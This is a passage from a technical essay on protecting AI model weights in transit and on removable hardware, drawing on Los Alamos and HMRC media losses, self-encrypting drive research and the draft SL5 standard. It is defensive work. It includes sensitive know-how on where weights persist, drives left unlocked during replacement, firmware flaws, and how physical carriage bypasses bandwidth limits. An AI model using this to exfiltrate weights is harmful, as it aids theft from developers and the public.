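NIST's control for moving storage media, MP-5 (reprinted in Open Security Architecture's *MP-05 Media Transport*), is much less specific. When media leave a controlled area, an organization must protect them, maintain accountability for them, document transport activities, and restrict those activities to authorized people. The organization chooses which media the control covers and how to protect them. An enhancement, MP-5(3), adds an identified custodian during transport.

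NIST's guidance mentions locked containers and encryption as possible protections, and it allows outside couriers. Each organization decides the details of record-keeping based on its own risk assessment. MP-5 therefore doesn't call for a second person, a numbered seal or any particular field in the log. A company could probably comply with one named custodian, a locked case and a tracking number, but these would be only a starting point for protecting a drive that a state would spend heavily to get.

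### Los Alamos, 2000: nobody signed the drives out

In 2000, two hard drives, each about the size of a deck of cards, went missing from a vault at Los Alamos. They held sensitive weapons data for an emergency team trained to disable nuclear devices. According to Route Fifty's *Top officials promise to solve mystery of disappearing, reappearing drives* (2000), staff noticed on May 7 that the drives were missing, when a wildfire threatened the laboratory and they went to move them to a fireproof vault.

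The drives turned up on June 16 behind a photocopier, inside the secure area but outside the vault. In the official review, *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, Baker and Hamilton (2000) concluded that no one could account for the drives for at least six weeks and quite possibly five months. Baker and Hamilton could not establish where the drives had been or what had happened to them.

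The most obvious missing record was a sign-out sheet. At a hearing that July, published as the House Committee on Commerce's *Weaknesses in Classified Information Security Controls at DOE's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories* (2000), the subcommittee's chairman said that 26 people could take the drives without leaving a written record. About half of them, including the vault's custodian, weren't on the emergency team. The laboratory hadn't changed the vault's combination since 1996, even though the list of authorized people had changed.

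The Energy Department's minimum rules had allowed much of this. A GAO official testified that in 1992 the department stopped requiring inventories, unique identification numbers and internal receipts for Secret documents in protected areas, and that it had never required sign-out sheets. Department officials said the changes were meant to make rules uniform across the government and to reflect new technology such as computers and copiers.

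Baker and Hamilton were more cautious about blaming the rules. They found no evidence linking the loss to any official policy or the lack of one, and noted that removing the drives without accounting for them already violated procedure. Their caution is fair, since a person willing to break one rule might also have skipped the sign-out sheet. But even an incomplete sheet would have given investigators a partial record to start from, and a daily count could have narrowed the period in which the drives went missing from five months to one day.

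The second failure was the delay in reporting. Staff were supposed to report a loss within eight hours, yet the laboratory's director didn't hear about this one until June 1. Some employees argued that the drives didn't count as missing until May 30, when colleagues confirmed that nobody had taken them to another laboratory for an exercise. Management rejected this argument. A sign-out record would have shown on the first day whether anyone had taken the drives there. Baker and Hamilton also recommended ending the department's "zero tolerance" policy on information security so that employees could report problems without fearing undue punishment.

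The laboratory's planned remedy included bar codes. Representative Bart Stupak objected that the new system would let staff count items but wouldn't show who had them, while the public library in Menominee, Michigan, could already track who had its books. A site needs both an inventory to count its items and a custody log to show who has them.

### Los Alamos, 2004: the disks that never existed

On July 7, 2004, staff taking inventory at the same laboratory couldn't find two classified zip disks. They set out to search more than 2,000 safes and vaults, and the director suspended operations, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004). The department also halted work with such media at its other sites, starting July 26.

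Brooks (2005), in *Testimony of Linton F. Brooks*, said that separate investigations by the University of California, the FBI and his own agency, which oversees the weapons laboratories, had all concluded that the disks reported missing from Los Alamos never existed. According to CBS News' *'Missing' Nuke Disks Never Existed*, the department's review found that bar codes had been recorded for disks that were never created. A local television report, summarized in *Missing Los Alamos Disks Never Gone* (2004), said investigators had found the bar-code stickers still attached to their printed forms. The FBI declined to comment on that report.

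The suspension lasted until February 2005, although many people returned to normal work after the first month. SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Denies $14M Costs for Los Alamos Security Shutdown* reports that the laboratory estimated the cost at $119 million and the federal agency estimated it at up to $367 million. The government also cut the university's management fee by $5.8 million, according to AFP's *US admits 'missing' disks behind Los Alamos purge never existed* (2005).

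The inventory correctly showed that the register and the shelves disagreed. The error came earlier, when bar codes were entered in the register without anyone checking that they were on real disks. Staff should register a new item only after two people have seen the number on the object. They should also account for unused labels, as they should for unused seals, so that they can trace a discrepancy to a label still on its backing sheet in minutes. At Los Alamos, it took several months to realize what had happened, Brooks told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing.

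Missing paperwork at the end of an item's life can cause the same confusion, because no one can be sure an item was destroyed without a reliable destruction certificate. In 2003, the laboratory couldn't account for nine pieces of classified media during a move to another building. The Energy Department concluded that staff had probably destroyed them before the move, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008).

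GAO also described the reverse problem, which is more dangerous. Inspectors found that staff had been late to document a new container of nuclear material. Until they did, someone could have taken it without any record that it had existed. An inventory check cannot reveal the loss of an object that was never listed, so the first entry needs at least as much care as any later one.

After the 2004 incident, the Department of Energy required its sites to count all such media and enter every item into a tracking system. Brooks described new central lending libraries, where full-time custodians check media in and out. He also thought the laboratory had too much media to track. The laboratory reduced its tracked media from more than 90,000 items in January 2004 to about 23,000 that September, and officials later told GAO that the number had fallen to 4,472. At one minute per item, a full count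 would take about 75 hours instead of 1,500, which makes frequent counts realistic.

### The UK tax authority, 2007: an envelope nobody could trace

In October 2007, HM Revenue and Customs, the UK's tax authority, lost two discs with child benefit records on about 25 million people. According to *Review of information security at HM Revenue and Customs* (Poynter, 2008), auditors at the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, had asked for the data. On October 18, a junior official left the discs in an envelope in an office out tray. He believed the internal mail was secure and traceable, but it kept no record of individual packages.

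The department's policy required a delivery method that left an audit trail, and its mail contractor offered such a service from the same address. Few of the staff involved knew about the policy. The best evidence that the discs left the desk was a colleague's memory of seeing an unusual yellow envelope in the tray.

Tracing the discs could still have limited the damage. One of the auditors looked for them in his office's mailroom on October 22 and complained the next day. On October 24, the official sent a second set by tracked delivery, which arrived the following morning. The auditors then had what they needed, and finding the first set seemed less urgent. Staff asked the auditor to keep looking, decided to allow five more working days, and filed a security report only on November 8, three weeks after the discs went into the tray. The discs were never found, and Poynter thought an immediate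 search might have had a better chance.

The replacement should have made people more worried, since it proved that the first envelope wasn't just delayed. A company can avoid this mistake by keeping the tracer open until someone finds the original, even if a replacement arrives.

An earlier transfer had already shown how poor the records were. In March 2007, an auditor took a similar pair of discs away by hand, kept them at home over a weekend and passed them to an outside accounting firm. They came back safely in April. When Poynter's team later asked who had handed the discs to the auditor, he named one official, while two others remembered doing it themselves. The team also could not establish who, if anyone, had approved the removal. A one-line receipt with an authorization field would have answered both questions.

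The loss was worse because the discs had only weak encryption and included addresses and bank details. In March the auditor had asked for a file without these, mainly to make it smaller, but staff sent everything because they thought another extraction might cost money. The police complaints commission (IPCC, 2008) called the office's data handling "woefully inadequate" but did not blame individual employees. That seems right, because the official who used the wrong envelope thought he was following the secure procedure.

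### A digital log that reveals later changes

Someone with access to a paper log can replace a page, and an ordinary database lets an administrator edit a row. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short, fixed-length value, and even a tiny change to the record gives a completely different value. Each entry in the chain includes the hash of the one before:

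hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.

A toy hash chain shows how changing one record affects the hashes that follow. Suppose three records are the numbers 41, 58 and 63. Start with h₀ = 0, and let each hᵢ be the remainder when (3hᵢ₋₁ + recordᵢ)² is divided by 101. The hashes are 65, 76 and 43. If someone changes the first record to 47, the hashes become 88, 58 and 13. Anyone who wrote down the final 43 can tell that a record has changed. Finding another record that fits this toy function is easy, but with a standard function such as SHA-256, trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

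Whoever runs the log could still change a record and recalculate every hash after it. Both parties to a handover should therefore sign the new hash, each with a private key on their own security token. Since every hash depends on all the earlier entries, a forger who altered Ruiz's entry in the example above would need new signatures from Ruiz, Cole and Haddad. The tokens have to stay with their owners, because a technician who borrows a colleague's token can sign for both of them.

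Someone can also delete the most recent entries, leaving a shorter but still valid chain. To prevent this, each site should send the latest hash to somebody outside its control after every handover. Comparing these hashes would also expose an administrator who showed different versions of the log to different people.

A hash chain protects entries only after people have made them. None of the three cases above required altering a record, so a hash chain would have prevented none of them. At Los Alamos in 2004, it would have preserved two bar codes for disks that didn't exist. A hash chain also establishes the order of entries, but not their true times unless an independent clock supplies them.

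A custody entry can pass every mathematical check and still be false, either because both signers agreed to lie or because they made an honest mistake. For example, if a thief has moved the label from D-20715 to a blank drive, the technician will read the expected number, the witness will confirm it, and both will sign an entry for the wrong drive.

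## Which AI hardware holds model weights, and what encryption changes

A custody log protects only the parts listed in it, but an AI server has dozens of removable parts, and sending two couriers with every one would be impractical. Some parts can hold a complete model for years without power. Others lose their contents within minutes, and a few hold no secrets but could do harm if someone altered them.

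The DGX B300, a server for training and running large models, has eight accelerators (the chips that do most of the computing), two ordinary processors, ten solid-state drives, network cards and a small separate computer for remote management (NVIDIA, 2025). The newer DGX Rubin NVL8 also has eight accelerators and the same total accelerator memory, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD*.

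### How much room a model takes up

The one-terabyte, trillion-weight model described earlier uses one byte per weight. Developers may instead use two bytes, which doubles the size, or half a byte, which halves it. Each of the DGX B300's two boot drives, which hold the operating system, is about the size of a stick of gum and can store 1.92 terabytes. Each of the machine's eight cache drives can store 3.84 terabytes, enough for three copies of the model. One accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory, less than a third of what the model needs, but all eight together could hold two copies.

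The large size of frontier models is much less of an obstacle to a thief holding a drive than to one sending the weights over a network. At two gigabytes per second, copying a terabyte takes a little over eight minutes. RAND (2024) expected model size to make theft easier to monitor or prevent, which is reasonable for a network, where a terabyte leaving the building is easy to notice.

Training also produces checkpoints, saved copies of a partly trained model that let the developer resume after a crash. A common training method stores a four-byte copy and two four-byte running averages for each weight, so a checkpoint of a trillion-weight model takes about 12 terabytes and would fill more than three cache drives. A thief could discard the averages and shrink the weights to one terabyte.

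### What each part holds, and for how long

| Part | What it may hold | How long it lasts without power |
|---|---|---|
| Boot drives | Operating system, logs, sometimes the keys to other drives | Months to years |
| Cache drives | Copies of weights, temporary checkpoints | Months to years |
| Drives in shared storage | Fragments or whole files of weights | Months to years |
| Backup tape | Complete models and old checkpoints | Decades in good storage |
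| Accelerator memory | Weights in use, normally unencrypted | Seconds, or much longer if very cold |
| Main memory | Weights on their way to the accelerators, keys in use | Seconds, or much longer if very cold |
| Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores keys | Keys | Until someone erases them |
| Network cards | Firmware and data passing through; on some cards, keys and stored files | Firmware, keys and files remain |
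| Management controller | Firmware, passwords, certificates, logs | Until someone erases them |

Leaving a solid-state drive without power is not a reliable way to erase it. JESD218, an industry endurance standard, requires a server drive at the end of its rated life to keep its data for at least three months without power at 40 °C. A lightly used drive can keep its data for years.

Cache drives are the easiest to misjudge because weights can reach them without anyone deciding to put them there. According to NVIDIA's *Storage*, which covers the related GB200 system, software can copy a data set to the local drives the first time a job reads it from shared storage, and this copying is invisible to users and applications. Training jobs may also write temporary checkpoints to the same drives. The research team may therefore not know that a failed drive held weights, and may mistakenly tell a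 technician that it never did.

Deleting the files doesn't guarantee that the data is gone either. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2026) point out in *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure*, a NIST draft, that flash drives don't overwrite data in place. The drive writes a new version of a file to fresh cells, and the old version can stay in cells that the operating system can no longer access.

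Shared storage holds the main copies of weights and checkpoints, and its controllers keep recently used data in their own memory. Backup tape holds older copies. An LTO-9 cartridge, a common type, stores 18 terabytes before compression. Automatic backup jobs write these tapes every night, so a company that carefully tracks its drives can still send its weights to an off-site warehouse on tape. Chandramouli and Hibbard mention theft of backup media on the way there.

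Newer clusters add a shared layer of flash for cached context, the intermediate results a model reuses during a long conversation. NVIDIA sells one called CMX, which can encrypt this data. Operators usually keep the data only briefly, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Cached context contains no weights, but it can reveal what users wrote. Thiergart and colleagues include model inputs and outputs among the assets the draft SL5 standard protects.

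#### Memory after the power goes off

Accelerator memory and main memory store each bit as a tiny electric charge, which leaks away without power. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman et al., 2008) found that this takes longer than most people assumed. Ordinary memory modules kept their contents for several seconds at room temperature, even when removed from the computer. At about −50 °C, fewer than 1 percent of the bits had decayed after ten minutes.

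Those tests used modules nearly twenty years old, and the stacked memory in current accelerators may behave differently. But a thief would need to act within seconds or have cooling equipment ready, so a module that has been without power for an hour in a warm room is very unlikely to hold anything useful. The hour should start when a technician disconnects the power, because pressing the power button only puts a DGX B300 in standby, with its management controller still running. Battery-backed modules, which some servers use, are an exception because they save their contents to flash.

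An accelerator also keeps its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and may have a permanent identity key. When an accelerator leaves service, the owner should remove it from the list of trusted devices. Otherwise, if stolen, it could still pass as part of the cluster.

#### Network cards and management controllers

A simple network card stores only firmware and settings, and the data passing through it is soon lost. NVIDIA's BlueField cards are closer to small computers. In the Rubin system, they handle encryption and connect the server to its storage, so they may hold keys. They also have their own storage, which can keep files after someone removes the card.

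The management controller lets staff restart or repair a server remotely, even when the server's main processors are off. Its storage is too small for a large model, but it holds passwords and certificates that could help an intruder get into other machines. In the DGX B300, the controller is on a replaceable module, which a technician could easily return to a supplier as an ordinary faulty part without erasing it first.

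### Why one drive may hold only part of a model

Storage systems often split a file among many drives to read it faster, a technique called sharding or striping. The DGX B300's eight cache drives generally work as one volume with no spare copies. Software splits a one-terabyte model into small chunks and writes them to the drives in turn, so each drive holds about 125 gigabytes. Someone who steals one drive gets only one-eighth of the weights and can't run the model.

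This protects much less than the split keys described earlier, because the stolen drive contains 125 billion actual weights. Pieces also add up. Suppose a recycler receives failed drives from many servers that cached the same model, and each drive holds one of the eight pieces at random. The expected number of drives needed to collect all eight is

8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 22.

Cache layouts vary in practice, so the pieces might not fit together this neatly. But a large cluster can have 22 failed drives without anyone noticing a pattern.

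A drive from shared storage may also hold more than a fragment. Developers usually save a large model as files of a few gigabytes each, and some storage systems keep complete copies of each file on several drives. In a small pool, one drive could hold every file. Unless the storage team can show otherwise, it is safer to assume that any drive from the pool holds weights.

### When a removed drive is unreadable

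Encryption at rest means encrypting data stored on a drive or tape. A self-encrypting drive encrypts data with a random media key that it generates internally. It protects this key by encrypting it with a second key, which it derives from a password or receives from outside. *Storage Security* (Hibbard, 2023) calls this wrapping. One standard method turns a 32-byte media key into a 40-byte wrapped key, and the extra eight bytes let the drive detect a wrong wrapping key.

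The drive keeps the unwrapped media key only while it has power. After a power loss, it can't decrypt the data until a computer supplies the password or outside key needed to unwrap the media key again. Someone who steals only the drive therefore can't read the data, provided that the drive works properly and the password or outside key is kept elsewhere.

That second condition can easily fail on NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA's *Managing Self-Encrypting Drives* explains that the software stores the drives' passwords in a vault on the same server, either in its file system or in the TPM. The server unlocks its drives automatically after a restart. This setup protects a single cache drive if someone removes it from the server. But someone who takes the whole server has both the drives and the vault, so only the server's other defenses still protect the data.

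NVIDIA prefers the TPM because the vault then survives an operating system reinstall, but this doesn't separate the keys from the drives. The TPM is also a replaceable part in some of these servers, and staff have to set up drive encryption again after a swap, according to NVIDIA's *Trusted Platform Module Replacement*. The old chip may still hold keys, so staff shouldn't discard it with ordinary broken parts.

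A separate key server is better for custody. Each AI server gets its drive keys from the key server at startup, so a stolen machine that can't reach the key server can't unlock its drives. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend centralized key management where possible. But a failed key server can stop the whole cluster from restarting, so the company needs to back up the keys and guard the backups.

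#### Encryption that nobody switched on

A self-encrypting drive with no lock set decrypts its contents for any computer that reads it. On NVIDIA's servers, administrators have to initialize the encryption software and then enable locking with a separate command. The software doesn't manage boot drives, so those need separate software encryption. Tape drives also write unencrypted data unless someone supplies a key.

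Drive replacement is a particular risk. NVIDIA's procedure begins by disabling drive management, which turns off locking on every data drive in the server. The administrator turns drive management back on only after changing the drives. If the failed drive was still responding when locking was turned off, it leaves for a supplier or shredder readable by anyone who can get it to work.

If one drive in 100 leaves with locking off, a company that removes 200 drives a year has an 87 percent chance of releasing at least one readable drive (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The custody log should therefore record whether each drive was locked and who checked. A good check is to connect the drive to an isolated computer that has no key and confirm that the computer cannot read the data. Chandramouli and Hibbard also want encryption systems to keep records of their own state, with regular audits, so that after a loss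 the company can show the data was protected.

Turning on software encryption after weights have been stored on a flash device may also leave unencrypted copies behind, because flash writes new data to different cells instead of overwriting the old ones.

#### Readable copies outside the drive

Drive encryption ends at the drive's connector. From there, the weights travel unencrypted to main memory and the accelerators unless something else protects them. Chandramouli and Hibbard use the term "point of encryption" for the place where data is encrypted or decrypted. They say storage encryption should not be the main way to keep sensitive data confidential.

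| Where encryption happens | On the drive | On the storage network | In main memory | In accelerator memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the drive | Encrypted | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| In the server's software | Encrypted | Encrypted | Readable | Readable |
| In the accelerator | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted | Readable during computation |

Encrypting the weights closer to the accelerator leaves fewer parts that need an escort. If software on the server encrypts them, a backup tape or a drive from shared storage contains only encrypted data, even if the device's own encryption is off. But a program that decrypts the model and writes a temporary copy to a cache drive puts readable weights back on a removable part.

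The draft SL5 standard has the strictest requirement. It calls for weights to arrive at the accelerator encrypted, with the key in a secure part of the chip that the rest of the server can't access. Current products don't fully meet it. In NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation in the DGX B300, memory isolation still depends on the server's main processor. Thiergart and colleagues add that commercial designs don't try to withstand physical attacks.

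### Flawed self-encrypting drives

A locked drive can also fail to protect its data. In *Self-Encrypting Deception*, Meijer and van Gastel (2019) examined the firmware of solid-state drives from Crucial and Samsung, including two portable models. They could recover all the data on several of the drives without any password or key.

The most basic flaw was that some drives didn't use the password to protect the media key. The firmware compared the password with a stored value and, if they matched, used a key it already had, so anyone who could change the firmware could skip the check. In another case, an old, unprotected copy of the key could survive in flash after the owner set a password, for the same reason that deleted weights can.

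The problem also affected users of BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows. If a drive offered hardware encryption, BitLocker could rely on it and do no encryption itself, so some users who thought they had Microsoft's encryption actually had the drive maker's.

These were consumer products, so current server drives may not have the same flaws. But the results show that an owner can't detect such flaws by ordinary testing. A badly designed drive would have passed the test with the isolated computer, because it would still have refused to release data without the password.

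Manufacturers issued firmware updates for some models, and in 2019 Microsoft made software encryption the default for newly encrypted drives. Independent validation also helps, and the NIST draft recommends at least Level 2 of the US government's current standard for cryptographic modules that protect sensitive government data. *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, 2026) lists two newer specifications that address key handling. One, L.O.C.K., is an open design that aims to keep media keys out of reach of the drive's main firmware, which was the weak point in 2019. The other lets outside keys control access to a drive. A buyer would still need to ask whether a particular drive implements either specification.

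The encryption method is also changing. Most self-encrypting drives use XTS-AES, which encrypts data in 16-byte blocks. The 2025 version of the XTS-AES standard requires owners to limit each key to 256 tebibytes of data and recommends a limit of one tebibyte, about 1.1 terabytes. A 3.84-terabyte drive is well within the required limit but would need four keys to meet the recommendation. NIST's *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* announces a draft that would adopt the 2025 version.

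Chandramouli and colleagues describe the danger as brute-force discovery of the key and call the risk high, which seems overstated. A volume of 256 tebibytes has 2⁴⁴ blocks, so the chance of a coincidence that weakens XTS is roughly 2⁸⁸ ÷ 2¹²⁸, or about one in a trillion. Such a coincidence would leak a little information about the data but would not reveal the key. Drives with locking turned off are a much greater concern for a company.

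Encryption doesn't guarantee that data is unchanged, either. With XTS, an attacker without the key can alter an encrypted block so that its 16 bytes decrypt to nonsense, which could damage 16 one-byte weights. The attacker could also replace the block with an older encrypted version of it. The recipient can detect both changes by hashing the decrypted weights and comparing the result with a hash that arrived separately.

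### Four custody classes

Custody requirements should depend on what someone could get from an object in its present state and from anything packed with it, so parts of the same type can need different treatment.

| Class | Examples | What someone could gain | Suitable custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext weights | Unlocked cache drive, unencrypted tape, whole server that unlocks its own drives | The model, or part of it | Two people at all times, with a seal |
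| Encrypted weights, key elsewhere | Locked drive whose key is on a separate server | Nothing readable unless the key leaks or the encryption fails | One accountable courier, a seal, and a hash check on arrival |
| Keys | TPM, boot drive with a key vault, key backup | Everything the keys unlock | Two people or a split key, always apart from the drives |
| Hardware with no secrets | New accelerator, unplugged memory module, cleared network card | A chance to alter it before use | Tracked, tamper-evident shipping and an inspection |

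If nobody can establish an object's class, staff should treat it as plaintext weights. This includes a failed cache drive with no record of whether it was locked, even though it probably holds only an eighth of a model. Staff should also treat an encrypted drive as plaintext weights if it is in the same box as its key, just as a military cipher machine takes on the classification of the key loaded into it.

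An object's class can change without anyone touching it. Accelerator memory stops holding weights soon after it loses power. An encrypted drive becomes more sensitive if its key leaks, as does any copy of the drive that a thief made earlier. The log should therefore record a reference number for the key that opens each encrypted drive, but never the key itself, so that staff can immediately identify the affected drives if a key is lost.

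Hardware that holds no secrets still needs protection from tampering, as an unkeyed cipher machine does. An accelerator's firmware enforces its other protections, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify the firmware could disable memory isolation and encrypted data paths. Drives and network cards carry the same kind of risk. A thief who wants the weights might have more success altering a new network card during delivery than stealing an encrypted drive as it leaves the facility.

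### Whether strong encryption makes escorts unnecessary

If a drive is unreadable without its key, paying two people to stay with it may be unnecessary. The NIST draft calls for at least 128 bits of security strength. An attacker who tried a billion billion keys per second would need about five trillion years, on average, to find a 128-bit key. A thief who bribed a courier or reached the drive overnight in a hotel room would get only unreadable data. Encryption also protects the drive when an escort is tired or takes a restroom break, and the DNS root's operators already rely on it to protect key backups in transit.

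The calculation is right, but an attacker would look for a copy of the key, a drive with locking turned off or a flaw in the firmware instead of guessing keys. Encryption means guarding a 32-byte key instead of a terabyte of weights. The key is easier to protect in an HSM but also much easier to copy. If the same two administrators can export the key and pack the drive, an honest courier does little to protect the weights.

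A thief can also keep the encrypted data and wait for the key to leak or for a researcher to publish a flaw in the encryption, much as the Soviets used Walker's keys on messages they had already recorded. The key therefore has to stay secret for as long as the weights are worth protecting, even if the owner destroys the original drive. AI progress shortens that period, since today's best model may be ordinary in two years, but a model that helps someone build weapons could stay dangerous for longer.

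A second courier adds little protection for an encrypted drive whose key is actually kept elsewhere. The second person is more useful during packing, checking that locking is on and that the box contains no readable copy, and wherever staff create, export or load the key. The draft SL5 standard still requires physical safeguards for encrypted media, which is sensible because an attacker with a billion dollars may know of an unpublished firmware flaw.

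A second layer of encryption addresses that worry more cheaply than a second courier. The company can encrypt the files in software before writing them to a self-encrypting drive from an unrelated supplier. The SL5 draft already requires encryption devices from two suppliers on links between buildings. As with two couriers, the benefit depends on the layers failing independently, so it is lost if both keys are kept in the same vault.

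## Carrying model weights between sites

In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then the company's latest reasoning model. The weights were for Venado, one of the laboratory's supercomputers. These computers have no connection to the wider internet, which is probably why OpenAI delivered the weights by hand. The journalist Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026, described the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

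Few other details are public. Vox didn't report whether OpenAI had encrypted the drives, whether the briefcases had seals, who held any keys, or what happened to the drives afterward. An announcement from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) covers the model's launch but not its delivery.

Even the number of custodians is uncertain. Vox's sentence refers to "OpenAI representative" with a word or letter missing, so it could mean one person or several. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* adds "an" when quoting it. Armed guards mainly protect against robbery, so if OpenAI sent only one employee, the guards wouldn't have provided two-person integrity unless they were also authorized to handle the weights and could recognize someone copying them.

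The return trip may have been harder to arrange than the delivery. According to Vox, Venado moved to a classified network in August 2025, three months after the briefcases arrived. A drive connected to a classified computer generally becomes classified itself, so OpenAI might not get back a drive it sends now. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which lost two hard drives from a vault in 2000, would have to store or destroy it. More deliveries seem likely, because the laboratory has since reported increased use of OpenAI's models on Venado.

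### Suitcases of drives in Malaysia

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March, two months before the Los Alamos delivery. Each had a suitcase with 15 hard drives. Their employer, which the article doesn't name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips that US rules keep out of China. The engineers planned to train a model in Malaysia and take it back to China.

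The drives together held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training, or about 1.3 terabytes per drive, an ordinary size. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gave a total of 4.8 petabytes by assigning 80 terabytes to each drive, more than any hard drive on the market could hold.

The engineers chose to fly because they expected an internet transfer to take months. At 100 megabits per second, 80 terabytes would take 74 days. Before the trip, staff in China spent more than eight weeks refining the data and the training program, because major changes would be difficult once the drives had left.

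On an earlier trip, the team had packed all the drives in one piece of luggage, but this time they used four suitcases to avoid attracting attention at Malaysian customs. They later flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including model parameters. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports*. Huang and Lin noted that layers of intermediaries made it unclear whether anyone had broken US rules.

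The flight home is the greater worry for a company trying to keep its weights from leaving. The training data filled sixty drives, but the results would fit on one. A guard looking for bulky luggage might stop the engineers when they arrive but miss the single, more valuable drive when they leave.

### What the draft SL5 standard requires

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues could make deliveries by hand routine. It would allow a company to have several Weight Enclaves in different places but not to connect them directly by network. Transfers that exceed an enclave's limit on outbound data must travel on encrypted media "with appropriate physical safeguards", a phrase the draft doesn't explain further.

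The draft is far more specific about people inside the building. Protected systems are in hardened areas called Red Zones, where two authorized people must be present at all times. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearance levels may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including a supplier's repair technician, needs an escort with that clearance throughout the visit, and the company must log what they do.

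Operations on weights also need authorization from two people, at least one of whom must hold the highest clearance. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing this technically, for example by splitting a key, so that one person can't ignore the rule. They consider it particularly important because a private company can't investigate its employees as thoroughly as a government can. The company would rescreen its most trusted staff every 13 months, but the draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a state.

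Copying a model to a removable drive is a weight operation and takes place in a Red Zone, so both rules cover the packing. The presence rule stops applying at the Red Zone's exit. The draft doesn't specify how many people must go with the drive, what kind of seal to use, or who may sign for it.

These gaps partly reflect the draft's purpose. Version 0.1, from March 2026, concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. It adds requirements to ten families of NIST's security controls, but not to media protection, the family that includes MP-5. Thiergart and colleagues intend the full standard to build on existing government baselines, which would supply the transport rules. But MP-5 leaves the number of couriers and the packaging to each organization, so a company would still have to write its own procedure.

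RAND's recommended controls for model weights include encryption in storage and in transit, hashes and digital signatures, secure backups, and a central inventory of models. Its physical controls cover badges, guards, cameras, and who may enter sensitive areas, but not how a drive should travel between those areas. RAND also recommends keeping weights on secure servers instead of local devices. A transfer drive is an exception to that advice, and a company should make the exception temporary by setting a date by which the drive must be empty or destroyed.

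AI companies have adopted some related protections. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it required two people to authorize access to its model weights and had begun limiting outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold them. But current best practices at leading AI companies fall short of SL5, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* from the Institute for Security and Technology, which houses the task force that wrote the draft.

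### Why a bandwidth limit doesn't protect a drive

The limit on outbound data works because models are large. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so sending it at one megabit per second takes eight million seconds, or about 93 days. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact limit to each company, since it depends on the model's size and how long an intruder might go unnoticed.

| Route | Average rate | Time to move one terabyte |
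|---|---|---|
| Cable limited to 1 megabit per second | 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |
| Cable limited to 10 megabits per second | 10 Mbit/s | 9 days |
| One-terabyte drive in a car for ten hours | 222 Mbit/s | 10 hours |
| Fast link between data centers | 10,000 Mbit/s | 13 minutes |

A car carrying one drive moves data 222 times as fast as the slowest cable in the table. If it carried the 80 terabytes from the Malaysian trip, it would average almost 18 gigabits per second, more than the fast link. A company could therefore spend heavily on limiting the speed of its cables, and someone could still carry a model out of the building in an afternoon.

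The bandwidth limit also gives defenders time. An intruder sending weights over a slow cable has to stay hidden for three months, and someone may notice the unusual traffic in the first week. Somebody who walks out with a drive only has to get past the guards once, so the enclave also needs a physical equivalent of the limit. One option is to let only one computer write to removable drives, keep it behind two locks, and count every blank drive that enters the room.

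Carrying an encrypted copy of the model outside also weakens the bandwidth limit, because a thief who has copied it needs only the key. A 32-byte key would cross a one-megabit-per-second cable in about a quarter of a millisecond. The limit therefore does almost nothing to protect that copy, and its safety depends on whether anyone can get the key out of the HSM.

#### Training one model at two sites

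Moving a finished model once or twice a year is manageable, but training a model across two enclaves would be much harder. Computers that train a model together must exchange gradients, the adjustments each computer calculates for the weights, normally many times an hour. Thiergart and colleagues mention the speculative possibility of exchanging gradients once a day on physical media for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error.

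For a trillion-weight model at two bytes per adjustment, each site would send two terabytes a day to the other. One delivery each way per day would make 730 deliveries a year. If one delivery in 1,000 had a custody failure, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 52 percent (1 − 0.999⁷³⁰). With two couriers on each ten-hour trip, four would be on the road every day. If each courier worked five days a week, covering all seven days would take at least six couriers, not counting cover for holidays or illness.

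The draft acknowledges that its rule might make training across several sites infeasible. A company that expects to train this way would do better to put more of its computing in one building, if it can get enough electricity there.

### A transfer from approval to receipt

Suppose a company has to copy a one-terabyte model from an enclave at Site A to one at Site B, ten hours away by road. The steps below combine practices from other fields with some inferences about what would suit model weights.

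| Step | Established practice or inference |
|---|---|
| Two people approve the transfer | Established practice for sensitive operations, and part of the SL5 draft |
| Encrypt the weights with a key for this trip only | Encryption is established; using a new key for each trip is an inference |
| Hash the encrypted file and check the whole drive | Hashing is established; checking the unused space is an inference |
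| Split the key and send the parts separately | Established practice for payment keys |
| Two people pack and seal the drive | Established practice for certificate authorities' keys |
| Two couriers escort it | Established practice for the most sensitive military material; an inference for encrypted weights |
| Compare the seal with photographs | Established practice in nuclear inspections |
| Verify the hash before releasing the last part of the key | Inference |
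| Account for every copy | Established practice for military keys; an inference for temporary files |

#### Approval

Two people approve each transfer, and neither should be a courier or the engineer who asked for the model. The approval identifies the file, the drive's serial number and the recipients. It expires after a few days so that nobody can use it weeks later to justify taking out a second drive.

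The approvers should first ask whether the weights have to move. If researchers at Site B only want to use the model, they can send questions and receive answers over the slow cable, because text takes up little space.

#### Encryption and hashing

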